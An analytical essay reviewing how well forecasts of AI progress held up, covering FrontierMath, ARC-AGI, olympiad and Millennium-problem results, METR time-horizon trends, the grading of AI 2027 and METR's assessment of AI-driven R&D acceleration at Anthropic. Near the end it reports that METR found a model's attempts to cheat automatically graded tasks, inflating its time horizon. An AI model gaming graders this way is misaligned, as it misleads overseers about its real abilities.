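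The first and last scores below are from the Chinese technology site 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the score for GPT-5 Pro. The next two are from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the June score is from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

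| Date | System | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% (revised version) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (revised version) |

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. No problem went unsolved for more than about 14 months. The word "potentially" in Epoch AI's statement makes it impossible to disprove, which is a good reason to ask test makers for a probability.

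The jump between May and June 2026 is probably exaggerated. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the revised version a month after the record on the original was 48%, so the revision may have raised scores. The revision probably also changed the number of problems, since a score of 97.6% isn't possible with 48 problems. The AI co-mathematician, a team of AI agents, also had no limit on how much text it could generate, unlike most systems tested on FrontierMath.

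Leaked answers would be a more serious problem. OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and could see nearly all of its problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). On Tier 4, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems OpenAI had never seen (25%) and three of the 28 it had seen (11%). The numbers are small, but cheating would have produced the opposite pattern. Also, Claude Fable 5, which scored 88%, was built by Anthropic, which had not funded the benchmark.

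The AI 2025 survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but later outside forecasts were too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted a score of 75% on the first three tiers for 2030, while the public predicted 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, passing the experts' forecast at least three and a half years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and AI passed 90% by September 2026.

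Forecasts made only a few months ahead were no better. In May 2026, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a median year-end score of about 68% and a 4% chance of 90% or more. Claude Fable 5 passed the median in June, and GPT-6 Astra passed 90% in September. The market was small and used play money, but its traders could see how fast scores had been rising.

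### Slow starts and fast middles

One reason people misjudge such tests is the shape of the curve. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so over time they tend to trace an S, flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. If the log odds of success rise at a steady rate *k*, the score *s* changes at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *k* *s*(1 − *s*).

At a score of 5% this is 0.0475*k*, and at 50% it is 0.25*k*, so the same underlying progress raises the score about five times as fast at 50% as at 5%. A test on which every model scores 2% can therefore seem to show no progress shortly before scores start rising quickly.

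Manifold's traders could have extrapolated from earlier Tier 4 scores. Between July 2025 and May 2026 the best score rose from 5% to 48%, a gain of 2.86 in log odds over ten months. Seven more months at the same rate would give 87% in December, and a straight line through the percentages gives 78%. Both figures are still too low, though they are well above the market's 68%.

The right curve is easy to pick in hindsight, though. Many participants in the AI 2025 survey made the same argument about the steep middle of the curve when they forecast SWE-bench Verified, and they predicted too much progress.

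The S shape also makes steady progress look like acceleration. The record on Tier 4 rose by 26 percentage points from July 2025 to January 2026, and by 57 points in the next five months. In log odds, the gains were 2.1 and 2.8. Much of the apparent acceleration comes from the shape of the curve, and revisions to the test could explain some of the rest.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the ARC puzzles

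*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a much broader test, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes to attract questions, and passed a question to human reviewers only if leading models had failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. The first published scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images.

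"Humanity's Last Exam" said in January 2025 that models could plausibly exceed 50% on its questions by the end of the year, because scores on earlier benchmarks had quickly risen from near zero to near perfect. Whether this came true depends on whether tools such as web search are allowed. In July 2025, xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy with tools, on the text-only questions. In November, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. Either way, the forecast was much closer than any expectation that FrontierMath would stay hard for AI for years.

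The puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, lasted longer. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones doesn't help. François Chollet released the first version in 2019, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

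*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) says the ARC puzzles were meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". It gives no date by which AI was expected to catch up, so there is no forecast to score, but the puzzles stayed hard for AI for five years. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024, when the winner of the annual competition reached 55.5%. Anyone who saw AI's results on MATH in 2022 and expected the same on ARC would have been wrong for some time. The same survey suggests that scores eventually rose because most of the puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, so a program with enough computing power can search through the possible rules.

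Later versions of ARC-AGI were meant to close that gap. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each. The best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition scored 24% with limited computing power. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the fixed grids with interactive tasks. Six months later, the announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% and called the benchmark saturated. However, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored only 62.7% with the standard testing software, which is low enough for ARC-AGI-3 to still distinguish between systems.

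### The mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad has an advantage over all these tests because nobody designs it with AI in mind. Its organisers set six new problems for teenagers every year, each worth 7 points. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of the 42 points in 2024, enough for a silver medal, and reached gold in 2025.

Few forecasters had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad so soon. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance by 2025 and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The result favours the experts, who gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

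Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, had already disagreed about the same event in an online discussion in late 2021. Christiano, who expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky, who thought sudden jumps more likely, put it above 16%. AI systems reached gold in 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by at least two to one. That is mild evidence about their wider dispute, since both thought gold unlikely. Christiano was right to doubt that AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by then, which he gave a 4% chance. The systems that reached gold solved five problems and failed on the sixth.

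In 2024 DeepMind was one point short of gold, and in 2025 it scored 35, the minimum for gold. With slightly different problems, the first gold could have come a year earlier or later. A gold medal in 2026 would still have been earlier than most forecasts predicted, but the superforecasters' 2.3% would have counted as a good estimate.

In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy made a prediction using a much cruder method. He noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should do so at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He says that mathematicians took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, and that the prediction now looks too cautious. One success doesn't show that extrapolating from two data points is a good method, but Szegedy named an early date when most careful forecasters would not.

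### Open problems

Unsolved problems are even harder to forecast than test questions, because they have no known answer and nobody knows whether existing methods can solve them.

The first Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI was Navier–Stokes, not the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives an AI-generated proof, with a version in Lean, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time.

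That was about a year after the LEAP experts gave median forecasts of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Spread evenly over the 28 months to the end of 2027, the 10% implies a 4% to 5% chance in the first twelve. But this comparison overstates the panel's error, because many panellists kept their forecasts low to allow for the prize's two-year wait. The 2030 forecast is a fairer test, since a proof from 2026 leaves time for publication and the wait. By that measure the panel was too cautious, but not by a large margin.

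The panellists' reasons held up less well than their forecasts. Several had cited Tier 4 of FrontierMath, where AI then solved under 10% of the problems. That score was on the early, flat part of the S-curve, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in the same week that OpenAI published its proof. Others said that AI could only apply known techniques, and that Millennium problems needed deep new concepts. The first claim may be partly right. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full one. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that the proof used many things "that people had toyed with" but had not put together. If so, known ideas could achieve much more than the sceptics thought.

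OpenAI's own researchers didn't expect their model to solve a Millennium problem either. In August 2026 the company announced solutions to ten open problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said the model had failed on other major ones, as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. A month later OpenAI tried a newer model on all six remaining Millennium problems, and it says the model solved Navier-Stokes. "We didn't expect it to solve any," Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

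The date of such a proof depends on money as well as ability. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours, at roughly 1,000 times the cost of OpenAI's earlier mathematical results. The date also depends on whether someone thinks to ask. One of the ten results in August was that a non-sofic group exists. Two models already on the market then proved the same thing in ordinary chats. It helped that somebody knew what to ask them for, but AI may have been able to solve some of these problems before anyone tried.

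Companies choose which successes to announce, so the record looks better than it is. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raises this objection to OpenAI's disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI had probably tried many Erdős problems until one worked, and a mathematician later got the same result from an older, public model.

A list fixed in advance avoids this. Epoch AI has collected 49 open problems in mathematics, which their proposers and referees graded for importance before AI attempted them. By autumn 2026, according to Yang-Hui He, ten had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. They included 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, 2 of the 18 "solid results", 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". The other 39 were still unsolved, so AI could not yet reliably solve open problems. The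 share solved didn't clearly fall for more important problems, though the numbers are very small.

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a cherry-picked example, because people had singled it out long before the proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes Yudkowsky as saying that it was the result most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. However, Alessandro Maria Masullo has drafted a 940-page proof without AI, which Masullo says is far from ready. If it works, it will be harder to argue that the AI's help met LEAP's rule for substantial assistance, which requires that people could not have managed alone.

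Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes Epoch AI's newest test, in which AI systems have a fixed budget to prove or disprove 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026.

### From mathematics to other hard tasks

AI mastered hard mathematics much sooner than most forecasters expected. Whether we should now expect the same elsewhere depends on why it happened.

Test makers prefer tasks that a program can mark and that AI can at least attempt. Few people would build a benchmark on which every system will score zero for two decades. Published tests therefore don't last as long as hard tasks in general, and we can't use their lifespans to predict when a robot will fold laundry. This preference doesn't excuse the makers' wrong predictions about their own tests, because they knew how they had chosen the problems. The S-shaped curve matters even less here, because it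 affects how fast a score seems to rise on one test but not whether ability in mathematics carries over to anything else.

A much stronger reason for caution is that developers can train models on answers that a program can check. *First Proof* (2026) points out that FrontierMath's answers, which are numbers and formulas, suit such training, and Lean makes it possible for proofs too. This may be why AI improved at mathematics so early. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* says that not long ago people expected mathematics to be among the last fields AI would transform. No program can check a wedding plan, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. People have to judge the results of the Remote Labor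 Index, which tests AI on freelance projects.

GPT-6 Astra's other scores support the caution. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, notes that in OpenAI's own tables the model scored lowest of those compared on Humanity's Last Exam, although it had saturated Tier 4. The model also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of finding ways to attack software, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of the perfect score seems to have come from familiar material. Attacks on software are easy to check, so checkable answers aren't always enough for a model to score well.

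Yudkowsky concludes more broadly from the Riemann proof that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including parts of AI research itself. On this view, progress depends on whether a task has a quick, reliable check, whatever its field. The record in mathematics is therefore a good reason to doubt a forecast of slow progress at making programs run faster, which can be measured with a stopwatch, but not a forecast of slow progress at planning weddings, which has no comparable test.

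## Checking the speed of progress against a predicted speed

Many long-range AI forecasts assume that a past growth rate will continue. If the rate is wrong, every date derived from it is wrong too, so the rate is worth testing separately.

The best-known rate comes from METR. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% time horizon of the best AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To turn this into a prediction, we need the horizon today, *h*₀, and the doubling time, *d*. After *t* months the horizon should be

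*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours when Anthropic released it in late November 2025, 13 months before the end of 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours, by the end of 2026. Doubling every four months would bring it to about 48 hours.

Those two predictions take more than nine months to diverge by a factor of two, and METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by more than a factor of two. One or two new models therefore aren't enough to tell which rate is right.

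### Did the seven-month rate hold?

The fairest test uses models that came out after the prediction. When Kwa and colleagues published, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 56 minutes in METR's original series. A seven-month doubling time would have put the longest horizon at 137 minutes nine months after that model's release, but Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes. The horizon had doubled 2.37 times, or once every 3.8 months. This gives a pace multiplier of 7 ÷ 3.8, or about 1.8.

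The uncertainty weakens this result a good deal. METR's interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and at 110 minutes the horizon would have grown more slowly than predicted. METR described the 2025 results as consistent with the historical trend.

In the revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, the older model has a horizon of 60 minutes and Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes, with a narrower interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Even the low end of that interval would mean a doubling every six months, if the estimate for the older model is right. So horizons probably grew faster in 2025 than a seven-month doubling time implied, perhaps nearly twice as fast.

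### How the revision changed the rate

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models with the new tasks, and none from before 2023. Some models were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the software that lets models use tools. As a result, nobody can compare the two versions over the whole period since 2019.

Instead, METR combined the old estimates for those three models with the new estimates for later ones, and got a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. (METR rounds this to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.) This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the three oldest models have the same values in both versions and strongly influence the slope from their position at the early end of the trend line.

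For the period from 2023 onwards, which both versions cover, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 with the new ones. The estimated time horizons of several older models fell, while those of several recent models rose, including GPT-5's, which went from 138 to 214 minutes. Between a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. The doubling time over those two years therefore drops from 4.8 months to 3.8, although neither model changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

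The estimated rate of progress depends even more on the starting year than on the choice of tasks. The last column below shows what a five-hour horizon would become after 13 months at each rate.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon after 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, either version | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 26 hours |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 41 hours |
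| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 62 hours |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 110 hours |

A forecaster could defend any of these figures as "the trend". The post *METR Time Horizons* put the revised growth rate at about ten times a year, compared with about three times before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

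Picking the starting year after seeing the data has the same weakness as picking a quotation after the event. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does better by fitting several kinds of curve and checking how well each predicts data left out of the fit. On three of four measures, including METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight trend from 2023. The best fit was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

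This is a reason to start a new trend with reasoning models, whatever its slope. It also suggests caution about the 89-day figure, because a line that starts in early 2024 includes the jump and may count a one-time gain as part of the lasting rate.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra had to choose among these trends to forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

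In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that, after ten more months at the recent pace, it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours by then.

Cotra's revision was very large. If we treat the January forecast as a bell curve on a scale of doublings, its standard deviation is about 0.84 doublings, and 100 hours is more than two doublings above the median. Cotra had therefore given about a 1% chance to reaching 100 hours, which became the central guess some weeks later.

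The measurement alone could hardly justify such a large change, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or more than two years of progress at the seven-month rate. Ten more months at that rate would raise a true horizon of 12 hours to about 32 hours. The same growth would raise a horizon of 5.3 hours to only 14, just below Cotra's 20th percentile, and a horizon of 66 hours to about 180.

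Cotra knew this and did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The collection contained 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), which would take a person weeks or months. Those projects had unusually precise specifications, which made them easier for AI than METR's tasks of the same length. All this is good evidence that 24 hours was too low, but it doesn't support any particular higher figure nearly as well.

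Cotra doubted that METR could write enough new tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year, so the forecast may never be checked exactly. If METR can show only that the longest horizon is above 24 hours, the January median will clearly have been too low, but the guess of more than 100 hours will remain untested.

Later evidence mostly concerns the 80% horizon, which is shorter and so easier to measure. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, estimates by eye that this horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every six and a half months over the longer run. According to the AI Futures Project, progress at the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario would bring the 80% horizon to about three working weeks by the end of 2026. At 40 hours a week, that is about 120 hours, or 35 times the 3.4 hours that LEAP's median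 expert expected. The horizon would have had to double about every six weeks to get there by December from the 3.1 hours that METR measured in May.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario contains many predictions besides time horizons. The team graded overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace in February 2026 and 70% to 90% in August. Both grades depend on several choices about what to count.

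One of the worst results was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. The team had predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but Claude Opus 4.1 reached only 74.5%. That gain of 2.5 points is about a fifth of the predicted 13, and the share is similar in log odds, at 16%. By the end of the year the best score was 80.9%, still below the 85% predicted for mid-2025.

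Predictions about computing power did much better, and the team called the growth in computing power mostly on pace. The simple average of all 15 grades was 75%, so if the seven grades for computing power had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category because it is much less sure about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there will be.

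Whether time horizons grew as fast as predicted depends on whether an error in the prediction is corrected. When the scenario came out, the team shared a graph of how coding horizons would grow, but the curve did not match the team's own forecasting model. The actual 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of the corrected one.

One reason to grade the published curve is that readers saw it. Another is that a forecaster who can correct a prediction after the result is known has an advantage. But the corrected curve better shows whether the team's reasoning was sound. The choice between them changes the total by 2.5 percentage points in a simple average of fifteen items. If time horizons were one of, say, six equally weighted categories, it would change the total by more than six points.

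Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead left some predictions out of the second grading because they were old by August. These were the mid-2025 benchmark scores, including the SWE-bench result, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Removing one grade of 19% from fifteen that average 75% raises the average to 79%. AI progress may have sped up between the two gradings, but part of the rise from 65% comes from the change in which predictions the team graded. Separating the two effects would require grades for the same predictions on both dates.

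Other items lowered the total for reasons that had little to do with how fast AI was improving. The team's biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, as measured by one opinion survey. A member of the team later agreed that this perhaps should not count, since public worry about AI doesn't make it improve faster. The grade for uplift (how many times faster AI makes work on AI software) was also low, partly because the team had overestimated uplift at the start of the scenario, in early 2025. That was a real mistake, but it makes the growth in uplift since then look slower than it was.

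In the scenario, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would take 32 months and arrive in late 2027. At 75%, it would arrive in mid-2027, and the dates for paces between 70% and 90% span only about seven months. The assumption that the pace will stay constant affects the dates more. In February the team expected slower growth in computing power and staff, which alone moved the date for full coding automation from late 2027 to mid-2028.

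### METR's study of Anthropic

AI companies use AI to build better AI, which could speed up progress. Outsiders can rarely test this, because the best evidence is inside the companies. Anthropic let METR examine its data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the result.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on staff numbers, training computation, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

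The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the benchmark performance of Anthropic's models rose on this measure before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the passages Zvi quotes, METR concluded from all the evidence that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

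The 95% interval covers only statistical error for one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave multipliers from 1.1 to 2.9. A multiplier of 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from no acceleration.

METR's acceleration figure depends heavily on unreleased models. The data included three that finished training between July and October 2026, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model because METR added newer models.

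Without them, it was possible to argue that there had been one jump and no lasting acceleration. Anthropic's older models had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. The preview of Mythos scored 5.8 points above that trend, about five months ahead of schedule, while Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model released later, was only about one point above it. A single jump of 5.8 points would raise one year's progress from 13.6 points to 19.4, or 1.4 times the usual amount. METR's figure of 1.9 times would mean about 26 points, so one jump of that size can't explain all of it.

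In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had given two reasons to doubt that a jump in the benchmarks would last. The jump was a single data point, and it might have come from an unusually large increase in training computation that the company could not repeat. The newer models at least partly resolve the first doubt. As for the second, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic.

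### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this figure very uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. On a simple reading, Anthropic would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

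Anthropic's staff report much larger effects on their own work. According to The Indian Express, users of the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because how fast one person works is not the same as how fast the company progresses.

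Both figures can be true. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work of building a model by a factor of 12 but doesn't change the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The job then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time, so the company moves about twice as fast. Speeding up the first part further would add little unless AI also shortened the second.

Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers. It could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

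### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and which conclusions depended on it, but METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

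Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to speed up too, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

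That defence is reasonable, but readers can examine only the AECI trend, the part of the evidence with the most obvious weaknesses, and have to trust METR about the rest. METR's conduct gives some grounds for trust. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also pointed out that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the removals.

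### Was the earlier period unusually slow?

Acceleration here is the later rate of progress divided by the earlier rate, so a slow earlier rate makes it larger. METR gives this as one reason its estimate could be too high, since Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025.

This is a serious possibility because the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the true rate before October 2025 was about a third higher than the rate calculated from the scores, that alone would lower Anthropic's figure to 1.4.

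The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano raise a different issue in their reply, rising inputs. A company that hires more researchers and buys more computing power for experiments should improve its models faster even if AI contributes nothing. But the old trend already included steady percentage growth in inputs, so they could explain an acceleration only if their yearly percentage growth increased. METR rules this out for training computation, and it saw figures for staff numbers, but readers cannot reproduce its division between AI and other causes without the missing evidence.

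AI assistance is itself a costly input, because running thousands of agents takes a great deal of computing power. An acceleration that depends on increased spending on agents would last only as long as spending kept rising, while one that came from better agents at the same cost could last longer. The published part of the report does not show which is true of Anthropic.

METR's figures also cover only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. But METR also notes that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that AECI has at times understated growth in AI's practical effects.

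### What people had expected

Few people had recorded a prediction of this acceleration. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Greenblatt's whole range is below METR's 95% interval for Anthropic but much closer to the 1.4 for all developers, so whether his forecast was badly wrong depends on which companies it was about.

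Zvi also puts the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, in which uplift reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026. But the scenario's figure covers only work on AI software, while METR measured how fast models improved from all causes, including training computation. If half of the earlier progress came from computation, and that half did not speed up, the other half would have to be 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. On that assumption, Anthropic was well past the scenario's figure in October, even after subtracting the share that METR does not attribute to AI. Yet two months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had graded uplift as one of the items furthest behind schedule. They used public information and their own estimates, and did not have Anthropic's internal scores.

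The speed of AI research also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which calls for stronger precautions once AI is dramatically accelerating the company's progress. In a personal reading of the report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and only calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

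Todd has since extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Like the seven-month forecasts, this projection assumes that a recent growth rate will continue, and the rate is now based on about a year of data from one company. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks.

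## Checking whether higher scores mean more ability at real work

Most of the growth rates above come from test scores. People care about these scores as evidence of ability at work outside the test, but scores can rise without any improvement in that work.

### How a score can mislead

Benchmark questions sometimes get into a model's training data, so the model can repeat memorized answers instead of working them out. A lower score on new questions of the same kind is a sign of this. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much lower on the rebuilt version of ExploitBench. Old vulnerabilities often have public write-ups, so memorization probably explains part of that drop, though the rebuilt version may also be harder. Benchmark makers can check for memorization by holding some questions back, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath.

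A developer can also train a model for the style of a famous test without using its questions, which people in the field call "benchmaxxing". Such a model does well on the famous test but worse on obscure tests of the same skill, or in daily use. Google reported a score of almost 78% for its Gemini 4 Argon model on DeepSWE, a test of finding and fixing faults in real software. But CzechCrunch's *Google po odmlce vrací úder, jeho nová AI má rozdrtit i ChatGPT* reports that some employees told Bloomberg the model struggled with actual coding, especially the design of user interfaces. Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu rejected the criticism. The complaints were anonymous, which makes them weak evidence, and Google's engineers were using Argon to rewrite an 800,000-line operating system. Trying to raise scores on a particular test doesn't always work. Epoch AI notes that some people at AI companies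 have the job of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified. Yet that was the benchmark on which the AI 2025 forecasters predicted too much progress.

A model graded by a program can sometimes pass without doing the task, so somebody has to inspect its work to detect this. METR inspected the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found attempts that it classified as cheating. The model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended. None of METR's original tasks involved dealing with other agents, and very few penalized mistakes.

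Faulty questions usually make a score too low, because a model gets no credit for answering them correctly. If they are limiting scores, the best models all stop at about the same score and fail the same questions. According to analyses cited by Epoch AI, 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so a model that solved every sound problem would score about 90% to 95%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so Epoch AI doubts that the faulty problems held it down. A score of 99% would be more worrying, because a model could hardly get it without having learned the faulty answers.

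### Naam's comparison

A more direct check is how often AI completes work that somebody wanted done. The writer Ramez Naam measured this in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), using data from two AI companies. Naam found that AI could handle tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes inside OpenAI, with 80% success. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, or about 6 and 9 hours.

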